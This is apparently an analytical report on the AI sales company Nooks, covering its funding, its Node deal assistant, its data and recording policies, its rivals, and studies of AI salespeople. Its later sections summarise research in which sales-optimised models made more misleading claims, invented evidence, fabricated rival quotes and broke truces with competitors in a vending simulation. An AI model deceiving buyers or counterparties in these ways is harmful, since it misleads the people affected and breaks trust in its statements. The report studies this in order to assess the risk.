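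But Kleiner Perkins also thought that AI would add most of its value in prospecting, because closing a deal depends heavily on human relationships and live meetings. Node works on the closing side. Models have improved greatly since Kleiner Perkins wrote this in 2024, but its argument was about buyers as well as technology.

Selling to large companies is a bigger departure from what Nooks has done before. A sales team can try a dialer for two weeks and see whether it has more conversations, but a bank considering an agent that reads its deals and drafts messages to its clients will involve lawyers and security staff, and may take most of a year to decide.

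That delay is a problem for the fund because, as Axios describes the method, it gets its money back only if a month's or quarter's spending wins customers in that same period. Suppose Nooks hires a team to sell to large companies for $1 million a month, and the first buyers sign after nine months. The fund would have put in up to $7.2 million for nine monthly cohorts with no customers. On a strict reading of the method, it would lose all of that even if the team later succeeded.

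General Catalyst would be unlikely to agree to this without some protection. It could give each cohort longer to produce customers, cover a smaller share of the new team's costs, or pay only for products with a track record. Under the last option, Nooks would pay for much of its expansion with freed-up cash. Outsiders could judge from any of these conditions how much General Catalyst trusts the new products, so the conditions matter as much as the $500 million total.

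The treatment of sales to existing customers is also unclear. If a company that bought the dialer in 2024 adds Node in 2027, Nooks might keep all of the extra revenue, even if the fund paid for part of the campaign, because the fund's money didn't win that customer. The contract could instead define such a sale as a new cohort. With net revenue retention of 135%, the difference would be worth a lot of money.

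### General Catalyst's stake in a rival

General Catalyst also owns part of Rox, a company that sells AI agents to account executives. The venture firm Sequoia led Rox's seed round, and General Catalyst joined it, according to Buhler and Chen's Sequoia post, *Partnering with Rox*. General Catalyst then led the Series A, an early sale of shares, as it announced in *Our Investment in Rox* (2024). GV's *Rox* puts the two rounds at $50 million in total, from GV (Google's former venture arm), Sequoia and General Catalyst. Rox was later valued at $1.2 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Rox Secures $1.2 Billion Valuation as AI Sales Agents Scale*.

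Rox's agents monitor a salesperson's accounts, flag risks and suggest next steps. Nooks promises similar features in Node. Rox designed its product for large sales organisations from the start, so Nooks will compete with Rox more often as Nooks moves towards bigger customers.

There is no public sign that General Catalyst owns shares in Nooks. The firm wasn't among the investors Nooks named in October 2024, and Nooks's equity funding still totals about $70 million. The careers page puts General Catalyst next to Kleiner Perkins, which could suggest that both are shareholders. General Catalyst may have a small, unannounced holding, since companies don't always name every investor.

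General Catalyst therefore profits from the two companies in different ways. If Nooks used the whole $500 million and the fund earned 20% on it, as in the invented example, the fund would gain $100 million, the most it could make. A 10% stake in Rox, also an invented figure, would gain $120 million if Rox doubled in value, and more if Rox kept growing. The fund's return depends on Nooks's new customers to keep paying for two or three years, while the firm's Rox shares would gain most if Rox eventually dominated the market.

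Venture firms often back competitors, and this market may have room for several. The more practical risk for Nooks is that Rox could get the cohort figures the fund needs for its forecasts and use them to decide which buyers to pursue and how low to price. General Catalyst has a strong reason to keep the figures from Rox, because other clients would stop sharing their accounts if it didn't, but Lee's announcement mentions neither Rox nor any safeguard.

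## November 2026: the Revenue Agent Platform and Node

The products Nooks launched on the same day as the financing are a large part of what it now sells. According to CNA's *AI sales startup Nooks secures $500 million in funding for expansion*, the Revenue Agent Platform, which AI agents and human salespeople share, covers tasks from first contact to renewal and had its "formal" launch on 4 November. Lynch was already using the platform's name in August.

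The platform has five kinds of agent, four of them running at launch. The last column shows the results Nooks advertises on its homepage for each kind of work.

| Agent | Job | Status on 4 November | Advertised result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound | Responds to buyers who show interest | Promised for the first quarter of 2027 | 20% faster response |
| Outbound | Finds, researches and contacts possible buyers | Running | Three times more meetings |
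| Deal | Keeps open deals moving | Running | 10 hours saved per salesperson per week |
| Expansion | Looks for further sales to existing customers | Running | None |
| Coaching | Helps salespeople practise and improve | Running | New salespeople become productive 50% faster |

The homepage gives a 20% figure for inbound work, but the Inbound Agents haven't been released, so the figure presumably comes from older tools. Further down, the page lists the gain in training speed as 40% instead of 50%. Ten hours would be a quarter of a 40-hour week, but Nooks doesn't say whose week it measured.

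### What Nooks means by a revenue agent

Nooks sets three tests for a "true" revenue agent. The agent must pursue an outcome, such as moving a deal to its next stage, instead of finishing one task and waiting. It must remember every call, email, person and objection for months or years, and it must learn from results. The company says that most AI sales tools pass one of these tests, "maybe two", and that learning is the hardest.

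A sales manager can check the first two fairly easily. The manager can give the agent a goal, such as a meeting with the finance director by the end of the month, and see whether it keeps trying after the first email fails. The manager can also ask it in June what the finance director objected to in January.

It is much harder to check whether the agent learns. It may do better after six months because the salespeople have improved or because OpenAI has released a better model. A fair test would compare an experienced agent with a newly installed one, using the same model and similar deals. Nooks hasn't published such a comparison. Its claim that an agent improves "with every interaction" can't be literally true, since an agent learns almost nothing from one unanswered email.

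### Node on one deal

Node is the part of the platform that individual salespeople use. Nooks calls it "the EA for the AE", an executive assistant for the account executive, and its first function is managing open deals. Node is supposed to contact the salesperson without being asked, unlike most AI assistants.

Suppose the AE selling scheduling software to the dental chain has a call with the operations manager, the finance director and the IT manager. The finance director asks how much the software would save, and the AE promises a cost comparison by Thursday. After the call, Node finds the promise in the record and drafts an email with the comparison. The AE corrects one price and approves the draft, and Node sends it.

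The finance director replies, but ten days later nobody has heard from the IT manager, who used to answer within a day. Node warns the AE that a member of the buying committee has stopped replying. The AE calls the operations manager and learns that the IT manager is worried about moving old appointments into the new system.

The deal slows anyway. Node searches the seller's past deals for similar chains that stalled at this stage and finds several that resumed after the buyer's IT staff spoke to an existing customer. It drafts an invitation to such a call, and the AE decides whether to send it.

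Each of these steps can go wrong. Software might record "I'll see what I can do on price", a polite evasion, as a promise of a discount. Node also can't detect a conversation that never reaches its records, so if the IT manager has been texting the AE's personal phone, the warning is false.

False warnings matter more for an assistant that interrupts than for one that waits to be asked. Suppose an AE has 20 open deals with five people on each, and 10 of those 100 people have lost interest. If Node flags 8 of the 10, but also flags 18 of the other 90 because they are busy or on holiday, the AE gets 26 warnings and only 8 are right. The warnings might still be worthwhile, since a call is quick and a lost deal costs a lot, but an AE who finds that about two in three are false may start ignoring them. Nooks hasn't published an error rate.

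Node also works backwards from the salesperson's target. In a sample exchange on the announcement page, a salesperson is $340,000 short of a $1.2 million quarterly target with six weeks left. Node answers that three deals "can close the gap" and offers to start with one that has just gone quiet. If the three deals add up to exactly $340,000 and each has an independent 50% chance of closing, the chance that all three close is one in eight. A useful assistant would give those odds and suggest a fourth deal.

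### The salesperson approves every message

A salesperson approves everything Node sends. At least for Node, then, "sent autonomously" in the August engineering report means that a salesperson approved the email without editing it, as happens with 96% of emails. Node therefore passes the company's first test only in a limited sense, because it can pursue a goal but can't contact the buyer until the AE responds.

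Approval protects the seller only if the AE reads the draft. The mistaken discount above would be easy to miss in an otherwise good email, and the buyer could reasonably hold the seller to it.

### What Nodes tell each other

Everyone working on a deal gets a Node, and Nooks says these Nodes "share what's working". On the dental deal, the AE and a technical colleague who answers the IT manager's questions might each have one. If a short diagram gets the IT manager talking again, the colleague's Node could pass that on, and the AE's next draft might include a diagram too.

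The announcement doesn't explain whether Nodes also share facts, whether a salesperson can keep something private, or whether lessons from one deal carry over to another. Other Nooks agents do spread lessons more widely. *Revenue agents that learn by doing*, a Nooks page for an August trade show, describes an agent that picks up one pattern and turns it into a play for the whole team.

A team should be careful about how quickly it does this. Suppose 30% of stalled deals restart whatever the salesperson does. A useless move tried on four deals will still appear to restart three or more of them about 8% of the time:

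4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.084.

If the team's agents try ten useless moves, the chance that at least one looks this good is 1 − 0.916¹⁰, or about 58%. Once every Node recommends the same move, few deals without it remain for comparison. Nooks could guard against these problems by requiring more cases before an agent shares a lesson, or by not recommending the move in some deals, but it hasn't said whether it does either.

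### Availability and price

In November the company offered a waitlist for Node. In the announcement, it invited customers to "Start Q1 with Node" without giving the year, but it dated the Inbound Agents to the first quarter of 2027, so it probably meant the same quarter for Node. The homepage still advertised Node in the same words on 3 December. Nooks's own sales team already uses Node, and Lee says it has made the team much more productive. Outside customers have not yet reported results.

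Nooks announced no price. Vendr, which helps companies negotiate software purchases, lists the prices of Nooks's older products as not public, but has data from 43 purchases. In April 2026 the median contract was $26,504 a year, and contracts ranged from $7,656 to $142,525.

Multiplying that median by 2,000 customers gives a rough revenue estimate of $53 million a year, towards the lower end of the $44 million to $176 million range estimated from growth rates. The true figure may well be higher, because a few large contracts pull the average above the median. But companies that use a negotiating service may buy more than most, which would make the estimate too high.

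### How the agents are supposed to learn

Nooks describes a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent proposes a move, based on what has worked before.
2. It rehearses the move against a simulated buyer.
3. After approval, Nooks sends the email or places the call through its own systems.
4. Nooks records whether the buyer replied, agreed to a meeting or signed.
5. The result influences the next proposal, and a successful pattern can become a play for the team.

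Nooks has an advantage over programs that only draft messages because it also sends them. If a salesperson copies a draft into another email program and rewrites half of it, the drafting program may have no record of what the buyer received or how the buyer responded.

Lee goes further in the announcement and writes, "We know which email wins the deal." Nooks can know which email got a reply. But by the time the dental chain signs, it may have received ten emails, watched a demonstration and talked to two of the seller's customers. It would be hard for anyone, including the finance director, to say which email won the deal.

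The company says it trains its agents on more than 1 billion real sales interactions. That number is plausible if it includes unanswered calls. A salesperson who makes 200 calls a day with a parallel dialer makes 50,000 in a year of 250 working days, so 2,000 customers with ten such salespeople each would make a billion calls a year.

Most of those calls would teach an agent very little about closing deals. At a 5% answer rate, a billion calls contain 50 million conversations. At invented rates of one meeting per 20 conversations and one sale per ten meetings, those conversations would produce 250,000 sales, or 125 per customer. Node is meant to get deals signed, so the useful data would be each customer's 125 sales and thousand or so failed meetings. Once these are divided by buyer size, product and stage, few would closely match any one stalled deal.

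### What changes when an agent learns?

Software can learn when its developers train the model, which changes the numerical weights that determine its responses, or when they leave the model unchanged and store more information for it to read. Nooks doesn't say which it means by "training", but its other publications contain part of the answer.

| What could change | Example from the dental deal | What Nooks has disclosed |
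|---|---|---|
| Stored records of accounts | The IT manager's worry about old appointments | Agents search these files |
| Written skills | "Keep emails to clinic managers short" | Agents propose them and salespeople approve them |
| Small predictive models | How likely the finance director is to answer the phone | Nooks retrains some scoring models on call outcomes |
| Simulated buyers | A sceptical finance director for practice | FullyRamped fine-tuned its voices; no details since |
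| The large language models that plan and write | How Node phrases the invitation | Outside suppliers don't train theirs on customers' data |

The first two rows come from the Nooks engineering report, the scoring models from Nooks' *What Is an AI Sales Agent?*, and the last row from Nooks' *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect in May. The policy describes the company's own models as "non-generative", meaning that they classify or score and don't generate text. For example, they classify whether a person or a machine has answered a call.

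Together, these documents suggest that most of what Node learns about a deal will be stored in files. Lynch also wrote that the system "isn't simply getting a smarter underlying model" and described it as learning how each customer sells. A Nooks marketing page makes this less clear by calling the agents both "custom-trained" and "built on frontier models".

Nooks may have started training its own language models since May. In August it bought FullyRamped, whose speaking buyers use generative AI. Nooks' *Online Data Processing Addendum* (2026), updated on 6 October, forbids the company to train "third-party generative" models on customers' personal data. On a narrow reading, Nooks could still train a model it owns on that data.

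A customer can read a stored file, correct it and ask Nooks to delete it, but removing a customer's calls from a model's weights is difficult. Learning stored in files also depends on another company's model, so when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better one, rivals with similar files gain as much as Nooks does.

### Practising on simulated buyers

Nooks already had simulated buyers for human salespeople. One of the buyers in its Prospect Bot is Jim, a vice president of sales who pushes callers to be clear and specific (Nooks, 2025). The company built these characters only from calls made by its own salespeople.

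That was a sensible way to avoid using customers' recordings, but it limits the knowledge the characters draw on. People who take calls from Nooks run sales teams. A dental chain's finance director has different concerns, so an agent that had practised on Jim might be badly prepared to call one. Nooks says FullyRamped's voices use each customer's own information, which should help.

In the announcement, Nooks doesn't say how an agent wins a rehearsal, whether rehearsals use speech or text, or what happens after a failure. Nooks also hasn't shown that rehearsal results predict results with real buyers. It could test this by ranking a few hundred moves by their rehearsal results and checking whether the top half also did better with real buyers.

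### Who may use the recorded calls?

Nooks's privacy policy allows it to train its own models on recorded calls. Users can opt out by email, though they may lose some features. Nooks also sends call transcripts and CRM data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which supply AI models, according to its *Subprocessor List* (2026). It sends recordings to Lambda Labs, which rents out AI chips. Contracts with all four companies forbid them to train AI on any data from Nooks, even with names removed.

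Nooks has separate rules for email. If a customer connects Gmail, Nooks promises not to train models on the Gmail data. It may use the emails and replies in its sequences to "improve" its email features, but doesn't say whether that includes training. The text of one customer's emails doesn't reach other customers.

Nooks combines call results from all its customers to score how likely each phone number is to be answered, and shares the scores with them. A finance director who takes a call from one customer may therefore get more calls from others. Sellers can opt out of this pooling in their settings.

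When a customer leaves, it has 30 days to ask for its personal data back, after which Nooks deletes the data in line with its normal practice. But Nooks may keep "Aggregated Data", a term that the October addendum leaves the main contract to define. A company deciding whether to let Node read its deals should check that definition before signing.

Rox, the rival that General Catalyst partly owns, states in *The applied AI lab for autonomous revenue* that it never uses customer data to train "generalized machine learning models". The promise doesn't mention other kinds of models, so it wouldn't stop Rox from using a customer's calls to train one of the "specialized models" it advertises on the same page. It may not be stricter than Nooks's policy, which openly allows some training on recordings. A buyer would have to ask both companies whether any model that other customers use learns from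 the buyer's calls.

### Consent to record

A Node that remembers what people said on a call needs a recording or transcript of it. In most US states, including New York and Texas, the salesperson's consent is enough to record a call, as the phone company Vonage explains. Elsewhere, everyone on the call must agree. Nooks leaves users to get any consent they need.

Nooks lists 15 states that require everyone's consent to record a call, including California, Florida and Washington. It groups Vermont with them because Vermont has no law on the subject. Companies using Nooks's software can turn off recording for calls to those states, or record only their own salesperson.

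The software uses the area code it dials to determine which state a person is in, which is a poor guide to where a mobile phone is. If the finance director moved from Dallas to San Diego and kept her old number, the software would treat her as being in Texas and record both sides of the call.

These settings also affect how much of a conversation Node can use later. If it has only the AE's half, it will find the promise of a cost comparison but may not find the finance director's reason for wanting one. According to Nooks, turning off recording in an older version of the settings also turned off transcription. Node would then have only the AE's notes to work from.

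Consent to a recording may not cover AI training. Forrester's *Privacy Advocates Come For Contact Centers* describes complaints under California's wiretapping law that companies recorded and analysed customers' calls without proper consent. Other complaints accuse software suppliers of training AI on the calls without clear permission, which could make a supplier an unlawful "interceptor". These are allegations about call centres, and a sales call to a business may differ. Nooks's opt-out is for its users, so the finance director would have to use her general privacy rights, such as California's right to have data deleted, and would first need to know that Nooks had a recording of her.

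### Is Node the first?

Nooks calls Node "the first AI personal assistant for sales". It made a similar claim in October 2024, when it launched what it called "the first AI Sales Assistant Platform". Nooks wrote in May 2026 that its earlier AI Assistant could monitor accounts and prepare a daily digest while the salesperson did something else.

HockeyStack's *The Deal Agent*, online by May 2026, describes the closest rival. HockeyStack, whose software analyses sales and marketing data, assigns an agent to every open deal. The agent reads the calls and emails, warns the salesperson when a buyer stops replying, drafts messages, and suggests the move that revived similar deals. In one example from HockeyStack's own sales, the agent proposed asking an investor to reintroduce HockeyStack to a buyer that had turned it down the year before, and drafted the request from the old email thread.

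That covers all three functions Nooks announced for Node. Node belongs to a salesperson and follows all of that person's deals, while HockeyStack has one agent per deal. Unlike Node, HockeyStack's agent can also act without approval.

Larger companies had already announced parts of the same idea. Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Pipeline Management Implementation Guide* (2025), published that June, describes an agent that reads calls and emails, updates the deal's record and identifies the next step. Highspot, which makes software for training and equipping salespeople, announced its own Deal Agent on 8 October 2025, according to Selling Signals' *Highspot's New AI Deal Agent Aims to Close the GTM Performance Gap* (2025). SAP offers a "Sales Assistant" that looks for risks in open deals and recommends responses. Salesloft promises early warnings of trouble in *How AI is Reshaping Strategic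 Deal Management*, and Outreach promises to fix such risks "proactively" in *The sales leader's guide to helping your teams win more deals*. HubSpot, a Nooks customer, has had an AI assistant in its own CRM since 2024.

Some of these are brochures, which can overstate what a product does, as can an announcement with a waitlist. Nooks may be first if "personal assistant" means one agent per salesperson that monitors every deal and offers information unprompted, but the claim then depends mostly on that definition.

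### Do rivals lack the record that Nooks has?

Nooks's better argument is that it has account records a general chatbot lacks. It had already made this argument for the AI Assistant. Lynch wrote in August that each action taken through Nooks adds to these records.

The argument is weaker against other sales companies. Outreach and Salesloft also send their customers' emails and see the replies. Many sellers use Salesforce's CRM to record whether a deal closed. Salesforce's *Agentic CRM* describes agents that act, evaluate the result and adjust, which is close to Nooks's test for learning. HockeyStack says that every deal its customers win or lose improves its agent's advice.

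Nooks has more phone calls than most, including the refusals that Lee values. But cold calls come at the start of a sale, and Node's first job begins once a deal is open. By then, much of the important conversation takes place in scheduled meetings and long email threads, which several rivals can also read.

A general assistant can also be given access to account records. HubSpot connected its CRM to ChatGPT in 2025, and Nooks offers its own connection. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, builds its own sales agents and links them to Nooks through MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to other programs. Nooks's privacy policy allows an outside platform connected this way to read the calls, emails and sequences that the user is allowed to see in Nooks. A company could therefore give Claude or ChatGPT much of the record that Nooks says they lack, and schedule the assistant to check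 every morning which buyers have stopped responding. The company would still pay Nooks for the dialer and the data, but it might decide it didn't need Node.

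## 2025 and 2026: independent tests of AI that sells

Until customers report results with Node, the best evidence on whether it will work is research on other AI systems that sell. Most of that research is about shoppers, voters and charity donors. Each result needs some adjustment before it applies to Nooks, because a shopper decides alone and often within minutes, while a seller to the dental chain has to satisfy three people and may need most of a year.

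### Trials with real shoppers

In the strongest studies, researchers randomly assign who gets AI, so the groups with and without it differ only by chance. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports such trials for seven uses of AI at an online retailer, each with between 30,000 and 13 million subjects. Prices and the rest of the sales process stayed the same. The trial most similar to Node tested AI that helped human sellers. Of about 200,000 shoppers, some dealt with Filipino agents who had AI translating for them in real time, and others dealt with agents who had no such help.

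A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3% compared with no service at all, mainly because more shoppers bought something. Returns and ratings got no worse. The dental chain already has an AE to call, so the gain from adding Node would probably be smaller.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared an AI seller, Javo, with human staff. Tannenbaum has no stake in Nooks, but he founded the company that makes Javo. The company trained Javo on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to no agent, to Javo, or to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in an identical chat window. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's usual human chat staff.

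Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a margin of error of about five points. It performed about as well as the human staff, with 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Javo buying, booking or becoming a serious lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

Some of the other numbers are hard to reconcile. Javo also beat the GPT-5.2 agent by 16.9% on revenue per visitor, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent at all:

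1.100 / 1.169 = 0.941.

An irritating chat window could do that, but the two agents looked the same until a visitor wrote to them, and only 8% of visitors did. Among those visitors, the conversion rate was 21.6% higher with Javo. For total revenue to rise by 16.9%, they would have to account for nearly four-fifths of it, unless they also spent more per order with Javo. The buying rates Tannenbaum assumed when he planned the trial would put their share of purchases below a third. He didn't register the study in advance or have an outside statistician review it, and somebody should check the data before a sales manager relies on the study.

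Only three of the 100 sites sold logistics to other businesses, and for those he counted qualified leads, not signed contracts. None of these trials gave AI to randomly chosen salespeople working on long business deals, which is the test needed to evaluate Node.

Tannenbaum cites a 2019 experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. He also cites research on customer support in which AI help raised novices' productivity most. New account executives may therefore gain the most from Node, but they are also the least likely to notice a mistake in one of its drafts.

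In the loan experiment, telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Javo also introduced itself as an AI, but it matched the human staff. People may have become used to buying from software since 2019, or they may care less when choosing a sofa. Node leaves the account executive in charge of the relationship, so the buyer may never ask who wrote the emails.

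### Can agents work in a sales database?

Researchers at Salesforce have tested a narrower skill, using a CRM. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) describes their artificial company, which has 25 linked types of Salesforce record covering customer service, sales and price quotes. An agent might have to draw a conclusion from a sales call, or spot a combination of products on a quote that the seller doesn't allow. *CRMWeaver* (2025), a paper on training agents for this work, lists the types of task, including passing a lead to the right salesperson and working out how long sales take. Most types have 100 examples from selling to businesses and 100 from selling to consumers.

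According to Tannenbaum's summary, leading agents in 2025 completed fewer than 58% of tasks when they received the whole request at once, and about 35% when the task took several turns of conversation. If an AE asks an agent to assign the dental chain to a colleague but forgets to mention that the chain has moved its head office to Texas, the agent has to ask for the missing information. Many agents in 2025 did badly when they needed to ask.

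Those scores come from models that Nooks's suppliers have long since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how Node will perform. Like Nooks's own SalesBench, the test has answers that a researcher can mark within seconds. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent can persuade a customer to buy, which is the main question.

### Running a software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested agents on decisions whose results arrive late, which makes it more relevant to a nine-month deal. Each agent ran a simulated subscription software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, paid for product development and negotiated with large customers, who might take days to reply to an offer. It had to use sales records, complaints and cancellations to infer how satisfied customers were and what they would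 pay.

The researchers ran each of 16 models three times. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with. The table compares them with a simple program that follows fixed rules and uses no AI model.

| Player | Cash after its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
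| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |

The comparison favors the fixed rules because the researchers tried many settings in the simulator and kept the best, while the models had to learn as they went. But the models' cash figures come from their best runs, so they overstate typical performance. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other attempts. Such failures would matter as much as the best run to a company that let an agent manage its deals alone.

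In their best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 won customers early, collected their money and let them leave, so both had no customers left well before the end. This was reasonable because Chen and colleagues scored only the final cash. But a real sales agent that pursued this quarter's target the same way would hurt renewals, which General Catalyst's fund also depends on.

One result supports Nooks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse inside popular coding tools than in the researchers' own simple program. The researchers suspect the tools' instructions, which were written for programming, hurt the models' performance. If so, a company that connects a general assistant to its CRM may get worse results from the same model than one that uses software built for selling.

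### How far can anyone trust a simulated buyer?

The customers in CEO-Bench follow fixed mathematical rules. A customer subscribes if the product is good enough for its price, no matter how charming the sales message is. Chen and colleagues chose rules because, in an earlier test, unrealistic promises could persuade a language model playing a supplier.

Nooks's agents rehearse on the same kind of persuadable buyer. Tannenbaum cites a cautionary result from SalesLLM, a benchmark in which AI sellers talk to simulated customers. When researchers swapped one simulated customer for another, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The best seller with one customer could therefore easily be mediocre with the other, which makes it more important for Nooks to check its rehearsals against real buyers.

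### Is AI more persuasive than a professional?

AI has now outperformed professional fundraisers in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus, chatted by text, and could then donate any part of the money. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

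The researchers also looked for the source of AI's advantage in separate experiments on political opinions. Champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write each 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly and included far more factual claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This matters for Node because a good sales email is short, and an AE who shortens a long draft removes much of what made the AI persuasive. The advantage could remain in a live chat with a buyer who wants every detail, so it may be more useful for the Inbound Agents that Nooks has promised for 2027.

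The effect on donations also faded. When the researchers gave the same people another pound about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This matters for companies that sell subscriptions, because they need customers to stay convinced until renewal.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up over eight weeks. The second used a normal chatbot. The third used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

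A product demonstration resembles the open conversation because the buyer has agreed to listen to a sales pitch. Months of follow-up emails are not covert, but a busy buyer can ignore them as easily as a chatbot's passing remark. If the comparison holds, Node will be more useful for getting the IT manager onto a call than for sending him better reminders.

Neither experiment was much like a business sale. In each, one person made a decision that cost at most a pound, with no rival offer to compare and no boss to convince. Hackenburg and colleagues also concede that experienced salespeople might do better against AI than the people they tested.

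A buying committee could make persuasion either more valuable or worthless. If three people must all agree, and each independently has a 60% chance of doing so, the deal closes 22% of the time. If better messages raise each chance to 70%, it closes 34% of the time, so a modest effect on each person increases sales by more than half. But if the IT manager is right that the software can't import old appointments, the seller needs an engineer to fix that, and no message will help.

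In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. His examples are mostly political. Sales teams keep their results private, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence about selling than about politics, though a vendor whose agent closed three times as many deals would probably publish the numbers.

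### Does learning to sell teach an agent to lie?

An agent that learns from buyers' reactions will repeat whatever worked, and sometimes an exaggeration works. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B:

1. The model wrote competing sales pitches for an electronics product, based on a real Amazon description. Its instructions told it to stay truthful.
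2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different life stories, commented on two pitches and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.
4. The trained model competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misleading claims.

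In one case, the description of a watch case said nothing about silicone, but the trained model praised its "soft and flexible silicone material".

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
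| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou summarise this as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different results. Llama's 6.3-point gain came from training on pitches alone, which raised misleading pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%, came with a gain of 5.9 points. Customers also had to choose one of two pitches and couldn't decline to buy, so "sales" here measures which pitch they preferred.

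The 14.0% increase is a rise from about 23 to 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024. That could be chance, since the untrained model's rate varied between 1.76% and 2.54% over three checks. The better evidence is that misleading pitches increased in all eight sales comparisons, four of which used a second set of simulated customers. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 cases. Qwen's results don't fit the idea of a bargain, though, because it became more misleading and sold hardly any better.

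A year later, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They trained small Qwen models to play prosecutors in old London criminal trials and rewarded them only for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so anything else the prosecutor asserted was an invention. With a stubborn juror, inventions rose from about one per trial to more than six. The behaviour carried over to a test where the model had to persuade a buyer to view a house.

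Some of the made-up claims weren't deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether their own false claims were true, the models often said yes, and further training made the models worse at spotting those claims. This weakens any safeguard that relies on an agent to flag its own false statements.

But Wei and colleagues also found that honest methods, such as logical argument, were associated with larger changes of mind. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest methods. The best results came from telling the model which methods were acceptable and penalising the others during training. Javo's results point the same way, though the figures are the vendor's own. Its training included 34,000 examples of limits, such as not promising discounts that the shop doesn't offer. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for the GPT-5.2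 agent, which had no special sales training.

Agents can also deceive without any training to sell. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed for a client's business usually deceived the client even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made them fabricate more but didn't help them win. The paper's larger argument is that deception becomes advantageous once agents learn from repeated rounds.

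The testing company Andon Labs saw similar behaviour in a stronger model. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's test, in which agents run a simulated vending machine business for a year and negotiate with suppliers, some of them hostile. In a version with three competing models, Claude Opus 5 made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model also invented rival quotes to get better prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. A sales agent might try a similar lie, such as telling the finance director that another dental chain is about to take the last discounted contract.

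### Could this happen at Nooks?

Nooks's agents could start making more false claims if they learn from buyers' responses and false claims get better responses than true ones. Nooks advertises that its agents do learn from buyers' responses. They probably learn mostly by updating stored files and shared plays, whereas El and Zou trained the model itself. But copying successful messages can have the same effect without training.

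Suppose 1% of a team's emails contain a false claim, such as that the software imports old appointments automatically. Emails with the false claim get a reply 4% of the time, compared with 2% for honest ones. If the agent models its next batch on the emails that got replies, about 2% of that batch will contain the claim. After five rounds the share is 24%, even though nobody has told the agent to lie or changed any model's weights.

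The outcome depends on what Nooks counts as success. A false claim about appointments may win a reply and a meeting within weeks, then lose the customer a year later when the clinics find out. An agent that learns from renewals would avoid the claim, but replies arrive much sooner and in far greater numbers. Nooks could check drafts against a list of approved product facts, or penalise unsupported claims as Wei and colleagues did, but it hasn't said whether it does either.

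Nooks has a person approve each message that Node sends. That should prevent the worst of what happened in the vending test, since an agent can't make a secret deal with a competitor if an account executive has to approve its messages. It also makes a named person responsible for what the seller promises.

Approval works less well against small falsehoods. The AE knows whether the software imports appointments, but may not know whether another customer really cut its missed appointments by 30%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An AE has more expertise than those participants but less time. If the AE approves 100 emails a day, 2.6% of them are misleading and the AE catches four in five of those, about one misleading email still goes out every two days.

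The AE may also have a reason not to look closely, since many salespeople earn a commission when the deal closes and customer success handles later complaints. Someone who reads one draft at a time also can't notice that false claims are becoming more common. A manager could find out by checking a random sample of sent messages every month, as Tannenbaum's auditors did with 5,000 conversations.

### More emails, or more sales?

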